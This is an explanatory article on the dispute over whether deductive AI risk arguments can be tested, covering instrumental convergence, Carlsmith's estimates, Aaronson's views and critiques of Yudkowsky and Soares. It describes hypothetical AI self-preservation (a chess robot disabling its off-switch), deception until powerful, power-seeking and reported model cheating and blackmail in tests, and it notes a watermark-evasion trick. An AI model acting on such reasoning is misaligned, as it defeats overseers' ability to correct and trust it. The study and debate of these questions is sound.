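# Machine-learning researchers' skepticism toward AI risk research that is not tested against real systems

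## Reasoning and experiment in AI risk research

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause severe harm and how people might prevent it. Some of that research began before anyone had built a system capable of the harm in question, so its writers reasoned from general assumptions about intelligent machines to conclusions about how such machines would behave. Many machine-learning researchers distrust conclusions reached this way. An argument can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, and nobody would find out without an external check (an experiment, an observation or a proof that could expose the error).

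The term "AI safety community" usually refers to the researchers, funders and organisations that work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The boundaries of the field are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Machine-learning researchers' skepticism is directed more narrowly at claims about future AI that nobody has tested against a real system.

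### How machine learning accepts a claim

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, inside it. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. A programmer supplies examples, such as photographs with labels or stretches of text with the next word missing, and a loss function, which is a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to make that number smaller, and the training program moves all the weights a small step that way:

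$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats the step many times. The researcher then tests the network on examples that were not used in training, because a network can score well on its training examples by memorising them. The programmer chooses the examples, the loss function and the shape of the network, but nobody writes down the finished behaviour, so the programmer has to run the network to find out what it does.

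A field that works like this relies heavily on experiment. Suppose a team announces that a new component makes networks better at recognising objects in photographs. Other researchers will want to see its score on a benchmark, a public set of test problems that everybody uses. They will also want baselines, the scores of older or simpler methods on the same problems, since a score of 84% means little until they know that last year's method got 83.5%. Finally, they will want an ablation, in which the team removes the component, trains the network again and measures the new score. If it is still 84%, the component did nothing and the improvement came from something else, perhaps a longer training run.

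Peer reviewers look for all of this before a conference accepts a paper, and afterwards other groups can try to replicate the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists three supports for this process: shared benchmarks such as ImageNet for images and GLUE for language, the release of code and data, and a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Navaie acknowledges that independent verification is limited even in mainstream work and that researchers get little reward for reporting failures. Still, outsiders with enough computing power can usually test a machine-learning claim and find out if it is false.

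### The deductive case for AI risk

Three writers did the most to assemble the older case for AI risk: Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). They wrote its central texts before modern language models existed. Their case is deductive in that its conclusions about future AI come from general assumptions rather than observations of AI systems.

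In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that goals are hard to specify because human values are extremely complicated, and people cannot see this by introspection. A list of sensible-sounding rules would therefore leave things out. It would also become outdated, since a machine given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggest that designers may have to build an AI that learns values by observing and questioning people.

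Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes technical failure, in which the code does not work as its author believes, from philosophical failure, in which the code works perfectly but the author has built the wrong thing. A common illustration of technical failure is the story of a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned something useless, such as the time of day the photographs were taken. Machine-learning researchers know this kind of failure well, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story's history and concludes that the incident probably never happened.

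Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately be trying to achieve, so we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what it ought to do. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which would be as useful to a machine that counts grains of sand or calculates the digits of pi as to a benevolent one. The thesis would hold even if there were objective moral truths that motivate anyone who grasps them, because a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, and it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine a goal of their choice. Bostrom thinks a simple goal such as calculating pi would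 probably be easier to build in than human values.

The next step concerns what a machine would do on the way to its goal, whatever the goal is. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be there unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example, in a talk of March 2008 whose transcript followed a year later (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), is a robot that plays chess. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and it picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

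$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

That is, it multiplies the value $U$ of each outcome $o$ by the outcome's probability given the action, and adds up the results. Suppose the value is the number of games won, and the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, in which case it wins none. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 900 expected wins. Disabling the switch takes time in which the robot could have won five games, so it is worth 995. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher expected value, even though the robot's goal doesn't include survival or the switch.

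By the same reasoning, the robot has a motive to protect its goal, since a future version that cared about checkers would win fewer games of chess. It also has a motive to acquire time, energy and matter, which help with nearly anything. Omohundro appeals to a theorem of economics to argue that a real machine would calculate this way. An agent whose choices do not fit the formula can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to drive in circles. A self-improving machine would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them where doing so did not take too many resources.

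Bostrom gave the idea its lasting name, instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, and he listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later researchers stated the claim formally and proved versions of it. Bostrom's own version is more qualified than its reputation. He says that an agent has little reason to remove all its inconsistencies if it expects no one to exploit them, that an agent may change its goals to make itself trustworthy, and that powerful rivals complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands.

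Together, the steps describe a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal and a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that AI that can do AI research might improve itself faster than people can develop safety measures. They also claim that an unsafe machine might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it reached its goal. This last claim matters most to the dispute with experimenters because, if it is true, we should expect a clean test record from both a safe machine and a sufficiently cunning unsafe one.

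### Why the two habits clashed

Some of the friction came from where the case for AI risk was published. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell in January 2006, there were no major works on the subject to cite. He and others then produced a literature largely outside the machine-learning conferences. The 2010 statement of the case was a report from his own institute. MIRI also published his long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008 about sudden self-improvement as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Some of the work was peer reviewed. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in his paper, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, and MIRI lists papers at established AI conferences beside its technical reports and workshop papers. But reviewers at machine-learning conferences, unlike philosophy referees, ask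 for a demonstration as well as a sound argument.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community that grew up around this work spread ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

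The subject matter was a greater obstacle than the venues. Omohundro said that he did not care whether a system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since the same pressures would act on all of them. He saw that generality as the argument's strength, but it leaves experimenters with no particular system to test. It is also unclear how advanced a system has to be. Omohundro spoke of "sufficiently powerful" systems and included every system under discussion at the conference. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a skeptical post on a Utrecht University site, took him to be describing existing kinds of AI. Somebody who reads him that way can look for the drives in current programs, fail to find them and conclude that he was wrong, while a defender can always answer that those programs were not powerful enough.

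The machines in the older texts also differ from the ones that machine-learning researchers build. Omohundro expected a system to end up with an explicit utility function that it would guard. Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand their creation well enough to vouch for it, as civil engineers do with a bridge. He compared the early hopes for neural networks, which the field went on to scale up, to alchemy.

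Yudkowsky granted that there are no actuarial statistics for AI catastrophe, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precisely confirmed model with which to bound its probability. He concluded that this lack of evidence made the risk more worrying. A machine-learning researcher might instead be inclined by training to withhold belief until there is something to measure.

Safety researchers have a serious reason not to copy the mainstream's standards unchanged. A benchmark measures how a system performs on average, whereas a safety claim is a claim that certain things will not happen. Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but in safety research the remaining 0.1% is the part that matters, and nobody can ethically run a test that could destroy civilisation. He concludes that safety claims need stricter checking than ordinary ones, but they do not seem to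 get it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers from areas that work on actual models, he found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was very small, he was the only reader, and he examined no mainstream papers for comparison, so the pilot cannot show whether safety research is checked less than mainstream research. It does suggest that working with real systems does not guarantee that anybody else will check the work.

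For years the two sides rarely argued with each other directly. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early review by a charity evaluator, found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the topic limited attention before 2015. GiveWell looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks and was largely unconvinced by those it found. Many critics were attacking the idea of conscious machines with bad feelings, while risk researchers were worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

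### A short chronology

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins its history of the field with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) goes back to safety engineering and the ethics of technology. The dates below follow the dispute over argument and experiment.

- 2001: The Singularity Institute issues Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent machine.
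- 2007–2008: Omohundro presents the AI drives, and Yudkowsky's chapter appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2012–2014: Bostrom publishes his two theses and then the book *Superintelligence*, which brings them to a wide audience.
- 2015: More than 8,000 people sign an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). GiveWell was unsure how many of the signers meant to endorse research on loss of control.
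- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns the philosophical worries into five technical problems, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens.
- 2018: OpenAI builds GPT, the first of its line of language models.
- 2021: AI safety still has no independent conference, though *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that safety workshops have become regular events at the large machine-learning meetings.
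- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises.
- 2026: Navaie proposes a written code of evidence for safety research.

### Two other kinds of skepticism

People who doubt AI risk research are often grouped together, though some disagree with one another more than with the researchers they criticise. One group doubts that advanced AI will arrive at all, or at any time worth planning for. *Should we be afraid of AI?* calls true AI "utterly implausible" and compares the fear of it to imagining monsters in a dark room. One researcher told MIT Technology Review that machines were still so stupid that "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. These are forecasts about capability, and more capable machines count against them. Another group has a methodological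 objection. Its members can expect machines to outperform people within a few years and still think that nobody has shown that such machines would resist correction. Progress in AI gives them better systems to test, but does not by itself show whether those systems would resist correction.

Another group holds that harms already happening deserve the attention. *Studying People to Study AI* records the criticism that AI safety's focus on technology sidelined AI's complex effects on society, and that the field's ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation) and related movements excluded outsiders. Safety researchers have since taken up broader subjects, including technical work on governance. Relations between the two camps still range from open confrontation to attempts to find common ground.

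This dispute is mainly about priorities. A critic could accept that a claim about future AI had passed every test and still want the money spent on helping people whom an algorithm is harming today. The complaint about insiders, however, is about method. People assessing an argument are less likely to notice its false assumptions if they share them.

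## The objection that consistent arguments cannot be checked

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew the people who built the case for AI risk long before he worked on the subject. He began blogging in 2005 and shared many readers with Yudkowsky and Hanson. He agreed with them that the laws of physics allow much better problem-solvers than the human brain, and that the arrival of one would be an enormous event. But he stayed away from the research because he could not see how anyone doing it would discover a mistake. In 2022 he decided that this had begun to change and took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI.

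### Aaronson's criterion

He gave his reasons in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said that scientists may have no way to work on a problem even if it is the most important in the world. To make progress, he argued, they need either a clear mathematical theory or experiments and data. Either one gives a researcher "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong".

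According to Aaronson, alignment had spent decades with neither a mathematical theory nor data, and he thought scientific progress almost impossible under those conditions. In quantum computing, the mathematics of what a quantum computer is had been clear since the 1980s and 1990s, so a proof could refute a theorist who claimed too much, even though physicists had only just begun to run experiments on an interesting scale. Nobody could explain most of the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, mathematically, but researchers could try something, look at the result and try something else.

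Aaronson compared alignment to string theory, where physicists lack both direct experiments and a full definition of their own theory. Filan objected that parts of string theory are rigorous enough to fill a mathematics textbook. Aaronson agreed, and said that string theorists had made progress by studying small pieces that they could define. He recommended that alignment researchers do the same. His criterion therefore requires only that some piece of the work be open to correction, not that researchers have a theory of the whole problem or run an experiment on a superintelligent machine.

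Aaronson also called much of the older research a form of theology, though he said he did not mean this derisively, since theology is the traditional name for reasoning about beings far wiser and more powerful than oneself. His more damaging objection was that critics can reject every possible safeguard with the same consistent argument, that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would see further ahead and get around it. People who start by assuming that the machine will be as far beyond us as we are beyond orangutans have already assumed that safeguards are hopeless, so they learn nothing about real machines by reaching that conclusion.

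By May 2023 he was more cheerful. In the slides for a talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that alignment had lacked both data and theory "until very recently", and listed problems on which he thought researchers could now make progress. One was his own project at OpenAI, a watermark for text. The model would choose its words to leave a statistical signal, which a teacher could later look for in a student's essay. The signal depended on runs of five tokens (words or parts of words), so a student could break up the runs by asking for an essay with "pineapple" between each word and the next, then deleting the pineapples. Aaronson listed this attack along with some possible repairs. Anyone with access to such a watermark can test whether it is weak by trying the trick, so the question doesn't have to be settled by argument.

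Watermarking is far from controlling a superintelligence. Aaronson told Filan that if there is a continuous path from today's models to dangerous ones, there should also be a path from today's safety methods to the ones we will need. He added that if there is no continuous path between the models, there may be less to worry about. This second claim is doubtful, because a sudden jump from harmless systems to dangerous ones would also break the continuity. Aaronson said in the same conversation that in that case he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we were doomed.

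### "Orthodox" and "Reform"

Aaronson had first described the split in a blog post of November 2022, also called *Reform AI Alignment*. He borrowed his labels from the branches of Judaism, calling Yudkowsky and MIRI "Orthodox" and himself and a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies "Reform". Several of the eight differences he listed were about politics or about which dangers come first, but three concerned evidence. He wrote that the Orthodox have limited interest in research on existing systems, while Reformers see it as one of the only ways to get feedback from the world about which ideas are promising. The Orthodox worry most about an AI that goes from innocuous to murderous within hours or days, while Reformers worry most about a slow disaster that informed people can see coming for decades. The Orthodox want to repudiate the norms of mainstream science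 as too slow, while Reformers want mainstream scientists to join them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who sided with the Orthodox, answered all eight points in the comments. He called the first four descriptions lopsided but basically right and the last four unfair. On speed, he said that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months, and that his own guess was a few months to a few years. He said the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science's help, but that it changes too slowly. He added that the two sides disagreed about strategy if Aaronson meant only that the Orthodox send their work straight to the AI companies without waiting for a prestigious journal, but that Aaronson had mischaracterised the Orthodox if he meant they had lowered their standards of evidence.

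Kokotajlo conceded, however, that feedback from existing systems was very hard to get. He called this a key tenet of the Orthodox position and the reason for its pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback from reality. But he asked Aaronson to explain concretely how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would show which methods could align a machine that might be deceiving its makers.

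Both men thought that alignment research lacked an external check, but they disagreed about whether the available checks tested the right thing. The answer depends largely on how the ability to deceive develops. Aaronson expected it to grow gradually, like other abilities. He described someone asking GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from the rest, without a reader of the code noticing. The model wrote a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. He put this at about the level of a preschooler and expected to see deception at a schoolchild's level before a master's. If he is right, researchers will have plenty of clumsy deception to study. His evidence was mostly that successive versions of GPT had improved step by step at mathematics. This makes gradual improvement at deception likely, but a machine might still not reveal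 each step to its makers.

### Three different complaints

People who say AI risk arguments cannot be checked may be making any of three complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

One complaint is that an argument with a false step looks sound to anyone who accepts that step, so the error goes unnoticed. A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, brought up an example from aviation. The Wright brothers began by carefully following the published aerodynamics of their day. When they realised that a lot of it was wrong, they collected their own data. Anyone who had only reasoned from the published figures, however carefully, would have carried the errors into every design.

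Another complaint is that nobody can measure progress. No score exists for comparing two proposals to align a superintelligence, so researchers can work for twenty years without knowing whether they have made progress. Theorists themselves often make this complaint. Soares imagines regulators who must decide which companies may build more powerful systems. One company reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI failed a test of deception, and a third that it will set its AIs to inform on each other. Soares expects that without a theory of how these systems think, the regulators would be unable to tell real solutions from fake ones.

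The last and most serious complaint is that no observation would count against the conclusion, because the theory's defenders could accommodate any result. This is different from the concern that errors might go unnoticed because an experiment is expensive or has to wait for better machines.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the most careful attempt to lay the argument out for inspection. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He divided the case into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He did not rely on utility functions, as older versions of the argument did, or assume a sudden explosion of intelligence.

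| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
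| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of any future open to humanity | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

If somebody else puts 80% where Carlsmith put 40%, in both places, the answer is four times as large, about 21%. The logic is the same, and nobody has made an observation that would settle which number to use. Carlsmith's 40% for the premise about difficulty combines several judgments. He thought that developers do not directly control or understand what a trained system aims at, which pushed his number up. But he also thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary testing would expose many problems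 unless the system was successfully deceiving its testers, and that it was unclear how common such deception would be. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares considered the same report and put the probability of catastrophe at 77%. He gave probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in a three-premise version of the argument. He had praised the report as clear and well reasoned, so the fifteenfold gap between the two estimates doesn't come from a failure to follow the reasoning. The gap illustrates the complaint about unnoticed errors, because at least one of the two men, Carlsmith or Soares, was badly mistaken about how likely the catastrophe was on the evidence they shared, and neither could point to a test that would show which.

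Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of a bias that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes several ways it could arise. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the product of the probabilities falls as premises are added. Somebody who never goes above 90% will give an argument with two premises at most 81%, and the same argument split into ten premises at most 35%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where developers have already deployed many power-seeking systems, the later premises may be much more likely than they seem now. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk.

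The result also depends on which probabilities are multiplied. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe, when he could have asked what must go right for lasting safety. If safety needed four separate successes, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of getting all four would be only 41%. When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for discussion, one commenter found the 5% estimate far too low and guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main difference between their methods. Carlsmith replied that not splitting a claim into parts is also risky, since it can hide how many separate things have to be true.

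The bias is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it does not support any particular higher figure. Carlsmith told his readers to hold the numbers lightly. He also mentioned two doubts that rearranging the premises cannot remove: that visions of the future this specific are usually wrong, and that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. His method does show where people disagree, because a reader who rejects the conclusion can name the premise they think is wrong. This makes an error easier to find by argument, even when nobody can find it by experiment.

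### Assumptions without evidence

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak and his co-author Ben Edelman ask which assumptions the loss of control requires and what evidence there is for them. They place the essay on Aaronson's Reform side. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much else, and they say that the assumptions they attack might turn out to be true.

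Barak and Edelman find two conditions necessary for an AI takeover. First, there must be powerful AI with long-term goals, on the scale of taking over the world. Second, in several key domains, the only powerful AI must be AI with long-term goals. The second is necessary because people will have AI too, and a hostile AI would have to beat people using systems that design, program and check things on request. They imagine two rival firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

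Their main reason is that the future becomes unpredictable for everybody. A better model of the atmosphere improves the forecast for the next few days, but beyond some horizon even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They think strategy is similar. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

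They also argue that long-term goals are hard to train. Reinforcement learning is training in which the system acts and receives a reward for success. If a wrong move at any step can lead to a dead end, and the chance of this is $p$, a system that receives its reward only after $H$ steps gets there with probability

$$(1-p)^H$$

When the chance $p$ of failing at each step is 5%, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 0.6%, so the system rarely gets a useful signal about long plans. They add that training on short tasks gives the system no reason to plan for later ones. A language model could make its text very predictable by writing "blah" repeatedly, since after ten of them the next is easy to guess. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded it only for predicting each next token of human writing, not for making later tokens easier to predict.

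The Swedish figures compare people only with one another, and human abilities may be too similar to show what a far greater ability would do. A commenter pointed out that a machine needs only one kind of strategy in which it greatly outperforms people, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, but developers have since used it widely on language models. Still, they were right to tie their doubts to facts that could change and to name research that would bear on the dispute, such as measuring how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different sizes. If larger models kept gaining an advantage as tasks became longer and noisier, Barak and Edelman would have to reconsider.

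### Whether anything could count against the conclusion

Three years later, in November 2025, a much angrier essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They would gain if readers came to share their view, which is a good reason to check each step of their argument but does not make any step wrong.

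They start by observing that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about the consequences of existing training methods. If those methods reliably produce minds with alien preferences, existing models should show some sign of it. Yet by their count, the chapter with the main argument contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and practically no empirical research. They ask for a theory supported by something people can observe now, and admit that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory of deep learning that has testable consequences only for future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

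Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendly behaviour of current models, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way and many different motives could produce the same politeness. Barnett and his co-authors respond by comparing this to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

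The cookie example is persuasive because we know a lot about coworkers. Millions of people have eaten office cookies without being poisoned, and a poisoner would need an unusual motive. Nobody has comparable experience of machines cleverer than people, and the theorists claim that such machines would have a common motive for concealment, because a machine that revealed a bad goal while it was weak would lose the chance to pursue it. Aaronson's talk included a more neutral version of the puzzle, taken from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Aaronson thought the solution was to prefer simpler explanations, and Barnett and his co-authors appeal to roughly the same principle. The dispute is then about whether an AI that behaves well until it is strong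 is an artificial construction like "grue", or a natural thing to expect from any agent that has something to hide and is able to wait.

Good behaviour should still count for something. Let $D$ be the theory that AI built by current methods will turn on us once it is strong enough, $S$ the theory that it will not, and $E$ whatever people observe in the meantime. Bayes' rule says how the odds between the theories should change:

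$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $S$ gives a 99% chance that the next generation of models will show no secret plotting, and $D$ gives a 95% chance, because on $D$ most models are either too weak to plot or careful enough to hide it. Somebody who began at even odds and saw no plotting should lower their confidence in $D$ from 50% to 49%. If they did see plotting, they should raise it to 83%. On these numbers $D$ is falsifiable in principle, but seeing no plotting is only weak evidence against it. A million polite conversations would not add much evidence either, if $D$ implies that the model would be polite in all of them for the same reason.

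The rule also means that the theorists can't treat present models as informative only when the models misbehave. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct by real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and say the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. If misconduct supports the theory, its absence must count against the theory, at least slightly.

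Barnett and his co-authors reply that everything on the list is human behaviour, since Hitler was a human being. This reply has the same fault they accuse their opponents of. The models learned from so much human writing that almost any misconduct will have some human precedent, so it is hard to say what would count as alien. Their main charge is also inconsistent. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions about current systems, but also that well-behaved language models are direct evidence against it, which would be impossible if the theory excluded nothing. The charge does survive as a criticism of the theory's defenders. According to Barnett and his co-authors, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to act in a friendly way, and each time new evidence arrived they said that their theory had always allowed for it. The defenders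 could remedy this by saying beforehand what they expect the next models to do, and how much a different result would change their minds.

Defenders of the theory sometimes answer that an endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it. No human player can predict the moves of a modern chess program, but anyone can predict that it will win. People are sure of that result, though, because such programs have already beaten strong players many times. Predictions of endpoints also tend to have consequences that can be checked earlier. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where to point a telescope next month. Carlsmith's claim has a date, 2070, so it can be refuted, unlike a prediction that disaster will come "some day". He chose the date partly because many of his readers should live to see the claim confirmed or falsified. But waiting until 2070 is a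 poor test for anyone who has to decide now what to build.

A commenter on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist that only empirical evidence counts. The objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and his colleagues call the lack of empirical evidence a severe problem but also argue against the book's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped our ancestors to reproduce and left us with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every weight in the network. On this view, training is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution, and an upbringing has fairly predictable effects on what people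 value.

### The first attempt that matters

The theorists' best-known reply is that the decisive test is one we must not fail. Soares gives the example of Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But his neighbours there are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. You can't infer from his good conduct in the town what he will do when nobody can stop him. Similarly, an AI that could really seize power would face a choice it never had in the laboratory, and we could predict that choice from its laboratory behaviour only by relying on a theory of how it thinks. Soares adds that new theories often fail when first used in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions in many fields, with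 only a few small anomalies, such as a slight error in the orbit of Mercury, yet it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

Barnett and his co-authors do not accept that there will be one decisive moment. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at about the level of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anybody simply to switch off and too weak to take over the world. During that time, people can find faults and correct them. They write that from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that this works while the models are weak. But they compare AI systems to captive dragons, whose owners are in trouble once the dragons are fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and his co-authors answer that dragons do not exist and so can't teach us anything about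 the matter. A slow increase in power gives people more trials, but the trials help only if a badly aligned system of middling power would misbehave where people can see it. An impatient or careless system probably would, but a patient one might not.

Soares's reply partly answers the complaint that no observation could count against the theory, because it explains why a clean record in the laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks. But it makes the problem of unnoticed errors worse, since a hidden mistake could be fatal if a theory has to work the first time. Soares himself says that the field is nowhere near having such a theory, and he would prefer to stop and find another route to the future, such as uploading human minds to computers. The example of Newton also applies to his own forecast. He expects that a powerful AI will by default care about nothing good, which is also a theory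 about conditions that nobody has observed. If theories often fail in new conditions, his may fail too. The outcome is then very uncertain, which is a reason for caution but does not support a confident prediction of disaster.

Soares is more useful on measuring progress, because he describes what real understanding of today's models would look like. Researchers could write by hand small programs that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could predict a model's strange failures before anyone stumbled on them. Several teams with these abilities would have competing accounts of what larger models will do. All of this can visibly fail, so it would satisfy Aaronson. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant illustrated how poor our understanding is by comparing current machine learning to ancient medicine, in which practitioners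 have a few shallow rules that work but can't explain why particular systems do what they do. Unlike ancient doctors, who could observe their patients, theorists of superintelligence have no such system to study.

### Concepts, and claims that are merely hard to test

Another reply is that experimental results need interpretation. Suppose one laboratory finds that a chemical released by a nerve cell disappears in one millisecond, another finds that the cell takes ten milliseconds to reabsorb it, and both results replicate. More measurement won't resolve the conflict. Somebody has to realise that the first laboratory was timing how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between two cells, which is a different process from reabsorption. AI research has the same difficulty. GPT-4 could answer moral questions convincingly, and some people took this as a sign that alignment was going well.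 Soares objects that it mostly shows the model can predict what people want to hear. The two sides agree on what the model answered but disagree about what those answers measure.

This reply is a good defence of conceptual work, and it counts against anyone who thinks a benchmark score settles a question about motives. It is a weaker defence of the deductive case, because the conceptual suggestion in the nerve cell example leads to further measurements that could refute it, while the three complaints are about reasoning that never leads to such measurements. The reply does show that errors can go unnoticed in experimental work too, when everyone in a laboratory shares a mistaken idea of what the instrument measures.

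Finally, a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Before the telescope, someone who said that the planets were other worlds would have been right but would have had no good way to show it. None of the three complaints implies that AI is safe, and a critic who concludes that a claim is false because nobody can test it is mistaken. But the complaints still stand, because they are about how much confidence anyone is entitled to have in such claims. Only a small fraction of untestable claims later proved correct, so a person who thought disaster very unlikely before hearing an uncheckable argument may reasonably still think so afterwards.

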